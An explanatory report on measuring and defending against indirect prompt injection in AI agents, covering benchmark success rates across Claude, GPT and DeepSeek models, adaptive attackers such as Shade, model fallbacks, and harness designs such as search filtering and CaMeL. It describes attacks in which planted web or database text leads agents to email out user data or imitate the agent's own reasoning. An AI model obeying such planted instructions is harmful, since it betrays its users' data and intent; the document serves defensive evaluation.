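Anthropic found a similar shortfall with a stronger attacker. Its system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, includes results from Shade, an automated Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks based on what works. In coding tasks with extended thinking (long reasoning before answering) turned off, Shade succeeded 0.7% of the time with one try and 17.5% with 200. If the tries had been independent, the success rate with 200 would have been about 75%. Revising attacks should make later tries more effective, so the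 differences between scenarios must have outweighed that benefit.

Some of these results rest on few scenarios. The 200-try rates for computer use are 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of one fourteenth. This suggests the test had only 14 scenarios, so each one changes the rate by about seven percentage points. A difference of one scenario would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do slightly worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%).

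It's easy to lose track of which test produced a figure. VentureBeat attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 to coding environments, but the highest single-attempt rate in the system card's coding table is 0.7%. The card presents the ART results in two charts, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't say which chart its figures match, so the 63% may include attacks by the user as well as attacks through planted text.

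Tests also differ in what they count as a try. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran five attacks 25 times each without changing them. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25, purely because of randomness in the model's responses. In ART, later tries draw on a pool of existing attacks, and in Shade they are revisions of earlier tries. Success rates after 25 tries can be compared across tests only if the tries were of the same kind.

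### When attackers adapt

CAISI's experiments also show that attacks can succeed much more often when they are designed for the target model. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The benchmark's strongest included attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments.

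Both rates are valid, but they measure different kinds of attack. The 11% came from running old, static attacks on a newer model. The attackers behind the 81% had studied the model, so that rate reflects what a capable team could do with time and access.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, made the same comparison for 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search and training methods as well as a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated methods generally propose an attack, measure its success, and use the result to improve the next one. The tuned attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

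| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context so that the model can tell them apart | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

All three rows come from AgentDojo, so the tasks don't explain the difference. The defences worked against the particular attacks researchers had been using to test them. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

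The automated methods discard many weak versions on the way to a successful one, so a 90% success rate does not mean that 90% of everything an attacker writes will work. In one comparison, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants "collectively" succeeded 100% of the time. One success by any participant was enough, so the human figure is closer to the Arena's count of scenarios than to its count of attempts.

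Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. This is the right test for a claim of security, but a poor guide to what a scammer who edits one web page will achieve. The researchers acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

Attacks on PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that it blocked every static attack on a GPT-4o mini agent. When they had a language model rewrite the attacks a limited number of times, telling it only how often each version succeeded, the success rate rose to 28%. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with a more powerful search that also had access to the classifier's confidence scores.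 The two studies may have used different agents, so the stronger attack may not explain all of the difference between 28% and 71%.

The defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend also did worse against stronger attacks. It uses a language model to rewrite tool results without any suspicious instructions. In their tests it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0%, which they describe as perfect security. When they built stronger attacks, including some that adapted to the defence, the rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks rose to 30%. The same attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against another defence, PromptArmor.

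### How much the attacker knows

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker. MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and treats any tool call that occurs both times as a sign of injection. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON got past it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy helped a little, but most attacks still succeeded without inside knowledge.

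Participants in the Arena knew less about the models than these attackers did, but they knew a lot about the situation. They saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The agent was certain to encounter every injection, and the organisers asked developers to turn off any classifiers and filters.

Someone who plants text on a public page has none of these advantages, so the Arena's rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning for most models, which may have raised some rates further. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks allowed 200 tries succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 28.6% of cases without extended thinking and in none with it.

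The Arena's rates are an upper bound with respect to the test conditions, but not the attackers' skill. Better attackers, or the same attackers with more time, could exceed these rates under the same rules, as work by Nasr and colleagues suggests. Multi-turn attacks could do even better, since participants had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt.

The Arena's overall rate of 3.2% is not far from the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for instructions they found on web pages, but the two figures come from very different situations and different models. In the web study, models summarised pages containing crude text by people who mostly had no particular target. In the Arena, skilled attackers who could see the conversation tried to cause harm without leaving a trace. If both kinds of attack had been run on the same test, their success rates would probably have differed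 much more.

Dziemian warns that even 0.5% is serious for an agent that processes thousands of outside texts a day. How serious depends on how many of those texts contain a skilled attack. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 texts a day and one in a thousand contains an attack as good as those in the Arena. At a success rate of 0.5%, the five daily attacks would succeed about once every 40 days, which is still too often for an agent that can make payments. Multiplying 0.5% by all 5,000 texts would give 25 successes a day, a thousand times too many.

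### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

A reader who comes across a success rate can usually work out what it is worth by asking a few questions about the test:

- What is the rate a share of? It could be attempts, submissions, scenarios or attacks that had already worked elsewhere. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only attacks that the model encountered, so a model can't score well by failing to reach the page.
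- What did an attack have to achieve? *Render Before Reading* reports a strict rate, which requires the complete harmful action, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts at the action with the wrong details. The Arena usually required concealment as well.
- How many tries did the attacker have, and could they revise the attack between tries? A comparison of developers' safety documents by VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for repeated tries on Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score on known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. A ranking of the three companies based on these documents would mean very little.
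- Who made the attacks, for which model, and what could they see? An old public set mostly tests whether a model recognises old attacks.
- Which protections were on? In Anthropic's browser test, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards.
- Could the agent still do its job? A low attack rate is worth little without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under the same settings.
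- What would a success have cost? CAISI's average of 57% covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program on the user's computer. The program is far more dangerous, and that attack also had a high success rate.

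## Are newer models harder to inject?

Newer models usually resist the attacks that worked on their predecessors, sometimes by a wide margin. It is much less certain that they would resist new attacks developed against them. Attack success rates from different tests can't settle either point, so the useful evidence comes from running the same attacks on both generations.

### The same attacks on successive models

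Gray Swan still runs its Arena competition and builds a fixed benchmark from the attacks that transferred well between models. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published results for 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
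| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Some newer models are harder to inject than their predecessors, but others are not. Opus 5 was clearly harder to inject than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it also did better than Mythos 5. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about as hard to inject as GPT-5.5, and the two less capable GPT-5.6 models were easier to inject than GPT-5.5.

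On 1 September, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic called the model its most robust to date on that test. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Most of the remaining risk was in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

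In the July test, Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% and Opus 5 scored 2.0%, almost two thirds lower. Opus 5 scored 4.8% in September, but by then the benchmark had new attacks and scenarios, and the test conditions had changed too. Comparing Opus 4.8's July score with Opus 5's September score would therefore wrongly suggest that the new generation had barely improved.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because several successive Claude releases had scored at or near the maximum. Eight months earlier, the benchmark had still revealed weaknesses in Opus 4.5. The high scores show real progress against those attacks, but the benchmark could no longer distinguish one new model from the next.

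Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a marked gain for a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

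PromptArmor, a security company, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The lack of successful attacks on other benchmarks may mean that the model is very resistant, or that few people had tested it. PromptArmor also has an interest in presenting its benchmark as the hardest.

### When an older model answers

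The September results for a model sometimes include responses from an older one. Anthropic runs its newest models behind classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When a classifier triggers, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The September tests included fallbacks for the first time, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these classifiers on.

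Falling back to an older model made little visible difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. An older model answered in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and attacks succeeded in 1 of those 1,653 runs, compared with 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. However, the older model had an easier set of scenarios, because fallbacks were most common in coding, where attacks hardly ever worked on any model.

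Fallbacks mattered far more in the coding tests with the automated attacker Shade, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking.

| Model | July, no fallbacks | September, with fallbacks | Share answered by Opus 4.8 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | not reported | not applicable |
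| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | none |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 0.45% | 9.70% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 9.26% | 95% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a row because Mythos and Fable models with the same number are one underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Their measured injection rate rose twentyfold between July and September because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was giving nearly all the answers, not because the underlying model became easier to inject. A harder test can't explain the rise, because Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks and its rate stayed the same.

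Fable 5.1 itself answered only 369 requests in this test, and no attack succeeded. If the true attack success rate were 0.8%, a test of this size would still show no successes about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not very precise. The classifier also diverted some requests away from Fable 5.1, and these may have included the most effective attacks.

Anthropic's browser test is a better comparison of the two generations. Attackers made 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 and succeeded 29 times. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11% of the attempts, or about 121, and 20 of those succeeded, a rate of roughly 17%. Fable 5.1 handled about 920 attempts, and 8 succeeded, a rate of less than 1%. These groups aren't random samples either, but the gap is large.

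A company that pays for the newest model may get an older model's resistance to injection for part of its work. Security-related coding seems most affected.

### A stronger attacker

Comparing generations this way has a more basic problem. Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the latest ones. Some of the newer models' advantage therefore comes from facing attacks that were developed against older models or their close relatives.

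For the same 40 coding tasks, Anthropic also reports results from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Sonnet 5's attack success rate rose about 65-fold, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked rose from 7 to 36. In July, Opus 5 had looked more than twelve times as resistant as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. When the stronger attacker targeted Opus 5, nine in ten attempts succeeded, and Anthropic confirms that some of these successes were against Opus 5 itself, not the fallback model.

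Fable 5.1 is a partial exception. It answered 2,826 requests from the stronger attacker, and none succeeded. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests. Dividing 56.87% by 64% gives an attack success rate of almost 90% against the older model. Fable 5.1 may really be harder to inject, but the classifier had again removed most of the attempts before they reached it.

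Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast, because it practised on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each. The result still limits what can be concluded from the July comparison. Opus 5 resisted a particular attacker much better than Opus 4.8 did in that comparison, but an attacker with more training closed most of the gap within one system card.

### What developers changed

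The most direct method is adversarial training, in which developers put injections into the emails, pages and files that a model reads during training, and reward it for finishing the user's task without following them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) draw on Google DeepMind's experience to conclude that a developer who makes a concerted effort can train a model this way without noticeable harm to its other abilities. This contradicts the common objection that such training makes a model worse at following legitimate instructions. They don't think the training is enough alone, since nobody can list every possible attack in advance. MetaSecAlign, a defence based on this kind of training, failed against tuned attacks, which supports their caution.

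Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority. Developer instructions rank above the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. OpenAI defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which depends on such a ranking. A hierarchy should help most when the injected text openly contradicts the user. Its application is less clear when a web page contains information the user asked for and also suggests a next step, because the agent is supposed to use some of that text.

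The third method is to automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models through self-play, where an attacker and its opponents learn from repeated contests. OpenAI built it because human red-teaming doesn't scale and its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. The approach seems to have worked best on direct attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time. If the model was trained against GPT-Red, these figures partly measure how well it learned to handle that particular attacker.

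The effect of this training is hard to separate from everything else that changes between releases. The best available case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of DeepSeek's small model on modified forms of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, using the same harness and planted message for both versions.

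| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo tasks | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDyn tasks | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| User tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| User tasks completed without attack, AgentDyn | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The new version was no better at the AgentDyn tasks (the difference is a single task), yet successful attacks fell from about 56 in 560 episodes to none, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the drop. Reflection AI also found that the new version went along with a simulated malicious user in 4.4% of conversations, down from 52.7%, which suggests that DeepSeek had put much more work into safety training generally.

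The planted message, which impersonates the user, was fixed and came from the public AgentDojo benchmark. Any developer could have trained a model on it or on close variants, so a score of zero may show only that the model recognises this message.

### Does extended reasoning help?

Reasoning before acting could help a model recognize that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, but it could also lead the model to justify complying. Anthropic's tests of the same model with and without extended thinking support both possibilities. The Opus 4.8 rows below come from the July card, and the others from September.

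| Test | Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
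| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |

The attack success rate was lower with thinking in five of the nine comparisons and higher in four. The largest improvement, for Opus 5 in computer use, comes from a test with only 14 scenarios. Five attempts succeeded with thinking, all in one scenario, compared with about 100 without it, across four scenarios. A few scenarios that happen to suit one setting could produce most of that gap.

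Opus 4.8 is the most puzzling case, since thinking more than halved its rate in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The browser figure may be less reliable than it looks, because Anthropic wrote in September that thinking can't be turned off in Claude Cowork, where it had run the July browser tests. It didn't explain how it had obtained the earlier results without thinking.

The July card also contained a labelling mistake that hid a possible benefit of thinking. A default setting had changed, so Gray Swan labelled some coding and computer-use runs of the Claude 5 models "without thinking" when the models were thinking. For Opus 5 in computer use, this made the rates for the two settings appear almost identical, at 0.54% and 0.39%. With the setting corrected, the rate without thinking was 3.57%, though fallbacks to Opus 4.8 may account for some of the increase.

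Reasoning probably helps models resist injection in computer use, at least the newer ones, and operators have little reason to turn it off there. But it isn't a general defence. The Arena's most successful strategy was text that imitated the agent's own reasoning. A model that relies more on its reasoning might be more vulnerable to this attack, though none of these tests isolates the effect.

### Do smarter models resist better, or follow orders better?

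The Arena found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to injection, too uncertain to show whether more capable models are harder or easier to inject. Some people expect them to be harder to inject because they are more likely to recognize an injection, while others expect them to be easier because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

In Reflection AI's tests, the models that completed more user tasks were generally harder to inject, which is fairly strong evidence against the belief that skill at following a user's instructions makes a model more likely to follow an attacker's. Five of the 11 models completed more than 90% of the AgentDojo user tasks when not under attack, and injections succeeded less than 1% of the time on each of them. Three models completed between 85% and 90%, with attack success rates of 3.0%, 3.1% and 17.9%.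 Two completed 75% and 84%, with attack success rates of 32.5% and 43.4%.

The belief has some truth for the eleventh model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which completed only 61% of the user tasks and had an injection success rate of just 1.2%. Reflection AI attributes the low rate partly to the model's failure to act at all. An attacker who wants a complicated action needs an agent that can perform it, so a very weak model can be safe because it is incompetent. Improving such a model may raise its attack success rate even if its judgement doesn't get worse.

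None of this shows that capability produces resistance. The Claude models are a good counterexample because they come from one developer. In July's browser test, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos 5 was more resistant, with a rate of 2.6% compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. A general ability to see through tricks should have helped Mythos 5 on both tests. Differences in training are a more natural explanation. Perhaps one model had seen more browser attacks, but Anthropic doesn't give enough detail to check this.

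Resisting instructions injected by a third party is also different from refusing a malicious user. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests in its agent tests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Someone choosing a model for an email assistant should therefore look for injection results, because capability and general safety scores aren't good substitutes.

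### Comparing one developer's models with another's

On the July benchmark, injections succeeded within 15 attempts a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a success rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are much larger than those between successive Claude models, so the developer seems to matter more than the model's age.

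Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's protections against injection and the other models through their public services, which may have protections of their own. These conditions should, if anything, have favoured Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic also leaves out models that people had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than a model that participants never attacked. The July figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro had this problem.

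OpenAI's own results are still a reason for caution. TechRepublic gives indirect injection success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Sol, the most capable model, did slightly worse than the other two. In the Gray Swan results in Anthropic's card, Sol did best of the three and Luna's rate was twice as high. OpenAI's rates are averages over attempts and Gray Swan's allow 15 tries, which might change the size of the differences but wouldn't normally reverse the order. The attacks must also have differed in ways that suited different models.

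An attacker trained on one family of models can also skew a comparison. Gray Swan tested Reflection AI's model, Beam, with a version of Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions. Reflection AI urges caution in comparing Beam with other models because the attacker had trained against Claude. It may exploit Claude's weaknesses and miss Beam's, which would make Beam look more resistant than it is. The Arena's reruns are some evidence against this, since attacks that worked on the strongest Claude model usually worked on weaker models as well. Nobody can tell how large the bias is without a second attacker trained on Beam.

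### Why last year's attack may now fail without a sign

An injection that worked a year ago may still be on the same page, but the model that reads it has changed several times since, and developers have had time to train on similar attacks. When the new model ignores the injection, it usually just does what the user asked. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 85.6% of AgentDojo user tasks without an attack and only 67.5% under attack, so a user might have noticed that something was wrong. V4.1 Flash completed 91.8% and 88.9%, so its work would show almost no sign of an attack.

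The attacker learns just as little. They may not know that the product has switched models, and if no stolen data arrives, they can't tell whether the model resisted the injection or never read the page. Fallbacks make the pattern even harder to interpret, because an old attack could fail repeatedly against the newest model and then succeed when a classifier sent one request to an older model. To an outsider, that success would look like luck.

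Operators can also misread an absence of successful attacks. If a team reruns last year's successful attacks after each upgrade and none of them work, that confirms only that the new model resists those attacks. The earlier version of Shade gave a similarly reassuring result against Sonnet 5, with a 0.3% success rate, but the stronger version succeeded in about one attempt in five.

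## How does the system around the model decide the outcome?

The same planted instruction can cause harm in one product but not in another that runs the same model, because their harnesses differ.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find hotels near a conference and email a shortlist to a colleague. One hotel's web page contains an instruction to send the user's recent messages to an outside address. The harness can block the attempt at several points, before and after the model reads that page.

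### Search and ranking

If the harness gives the model ten search results and the hostile page ranks eleventh, the attempt fails. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often a page built for a particular query gets past this step. They set up a search engine over 5,183 scientific abstracts and added pages containing instructions, each using one of four familiar kinds of search spam to look relevant. They ran 300 test queries with three ranking methods, with and without a filter they designed.

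| Ranking method | Planted page in top ten, no filter | Planted page in top ten, with filter | Harmless results withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| A mixture of the two | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The filter scores each page on its relevance, its signs of search spam and how much its wording resembles an instruction. It withholds pages with a high combined score and moves the next results up. This appears to keep most injection attempts from reaching the model, and the quality of ordinary search results hardly changed. However, the researchers tested the filter on the same four kinds of spam they had used to develop it, and nobody revised the pages to get past it.

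The unfiltered rates are probably higher than most planted text could achieve, because the collection was tiny compared with the web and the researchers wrote each page for a query they already knew.

A planted page can also appear in the search results without changing the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues selected 104 cases in which the planted page was among the top five unfiltered results, and gave those results to two models that had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim. Because they chose the cases this way, the figure doesn't show how often planted pages reach the top five. They confirmed no hijacks. The filter removed 83 of the 104 pages, but since no attack was confirmed to work without it, the experiment can't show that removing them prevented any hijacks.

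The absence of hijacks is weak evidence that models resist such pages. Both models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were small and compressed to four-bit form. Even without planted text, they chose the right verdict out of three only 38% to 52% of the time. Some planted instructions asked for text in cipher, and five responses that first looked like hijacks did not contain the requested cipher. A model that tried to obey and failed would have counted as unhijacked. Even for these two models, if attacks truly succeeded nearly 3% of the time, a test of 104 independent cases would still show no successes about one time in twenty.

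Four cases stayed unresolved in every group of 104. Their instructions asked for a substitution cipher without fully defining it, so nobody could check whether a response had used it. The same four were unresolved in the runs without planted text, so they reflect an unclear test and are not evidence of how close the attacks came to succeeding.

### From web page to model input

Published tests mostly cover cases where the agent fetches the injected content. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that its computer-use test places injections where the model can always discover them, and that its browser test counts only injections the model viewed. Neither test measures how often a real agent would miss the page containing the injection.

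Conversion can remove the planted text, but it can also remove the clues that the text was hidden. This may be why models in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues followed planted instructions most often when the input was plain text.

Shortening a source can accidentally remove an injected instruction. Zhou and colleagues limited each source to 450 characters, roughly 75 words, but kept both the opening of the page and the instruction at the end. A harness that kept only the first 450 characters would have removed many of the instructions. Their result therefore applies to injected text that remains after shortening.

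Summarising untrusted text may not stop an injection, because one model's summary can pass the instruction on to the next model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents running on GPT-5.2. The first read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent had the records summarised, and the third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction survived the summary, and the third agent sent the email as well as the Slack message. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

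### The setting in which the model acts

Once the text reaches the model, success rates differ greatly between coding, browsing and operating a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that the same attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt in a graphical one. By the 200th attempt, the graphical success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

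The card confirms all of these figures, but not that the attack was the same.

| Setting for Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with extended thinking | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding, with extended thinking | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, with extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Computer use, with extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
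| Browser, without extended thinking | 1 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| Browser, without extended thinking | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |

Gray Swan had strengthened its automated attacker for the computer-use test because Opus 4.5 already scored 0% against the old version. Against that version, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% with extended thinking, and 7.14% within 200 attempts without it. So the attacker explains much more of the difference between 0% and 78.6% than VentureBeat's account suggests. Computer use may still be harder to defend than coding, but the card has no test of both settings with the same attacker. A low rate in coding may not last, as tests of Opus 5 with the stronger version of Shade later showed.

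The safeguards in the table are mostly classifiers that look for injections and alert the model, which then decides what to do. In computer use, they nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt, but they helped less when the attacker could try many times. If this test had 14 scenarios, as the earlier version apparently did, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them within 200 attempts without safeguards and in 8 with them. Anthropic expects lower success rates in real deployments, where situations are messier and attackers have fewer advantages.

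In the browser tests, safeguards made Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as resistant to attack as the newer Opus 4.6 was without them. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 49.4% of 389 scenarios, compared with 2.8% for Opus 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 fell to 2.1%.

Both combinations may still be vulnerable to better attacks. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.4% of cases in a browser test without safeguards and 7.4% with them. The same model had scored under 3% in February, so the later test must have been much harder. The safeguards still stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

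A safeguard also has to avoid interrupting legitimate work. Anthropic replaced its earlier browser protections with ones that raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in production traffic. With the new protections, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in three of the 389 scenarios instead of one, a small difference that could easily be chance.

### Planning before reading

Classifiers and training try to make the model judge hostile text correctly. Another approach is to build the agent so that the text has no say in which actions it takes. Willison proposed such a design in 2023 under the name "dual LLM", and researchers at Google DeepMind developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how CaMeL works. Applied to the hotel request, the steps are these:

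1. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: search for hotels, extract the names and prices, send the list to the colleague.
2. The harness runs the program. It stores the web pages it retrieves as variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the pages and fills in the names and prices. It has no tools.
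4. The harness labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model. That model may follow it, but it can't send anything, and the program contains no step that opens the user's messages. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only the sequences of actions in a plan made from trusted information.

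The hostile page can still change the values, for example by making the quarantined model report a false price or, in a different task, a wrong email address. The labels and policies are meant to handle such cases. A policy can block a private document from being sent to an address that came from a web page.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the separation with no policies switched on. They used MultiAgentDojo, their version of the AgentDojo benchmark, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to two to four specialists. Each figure below comes from 949 attacks.

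| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from the two older models that did worst without protection. GPT-5.5 could not improve because its attack success rate was already zero without protection, although the researchers warn that this may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

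The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way as the applicant database demonstration, in which all three agents were running CaMeL. The coordinating agent kept the records out of its own plan but put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The extended version prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the harness rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A company that buys several agents can't assume that they are secure when one calls another, even if each is secure alone.

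### The cost in completed tasks

A planner that can't read outside text has to write every step in advance, so it can't plan a task that depends on what an email contains, such as a list of jobs to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most lost tasks failed for this reason.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Extending the protection across agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The loss seems to shrink as models become better at planning, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

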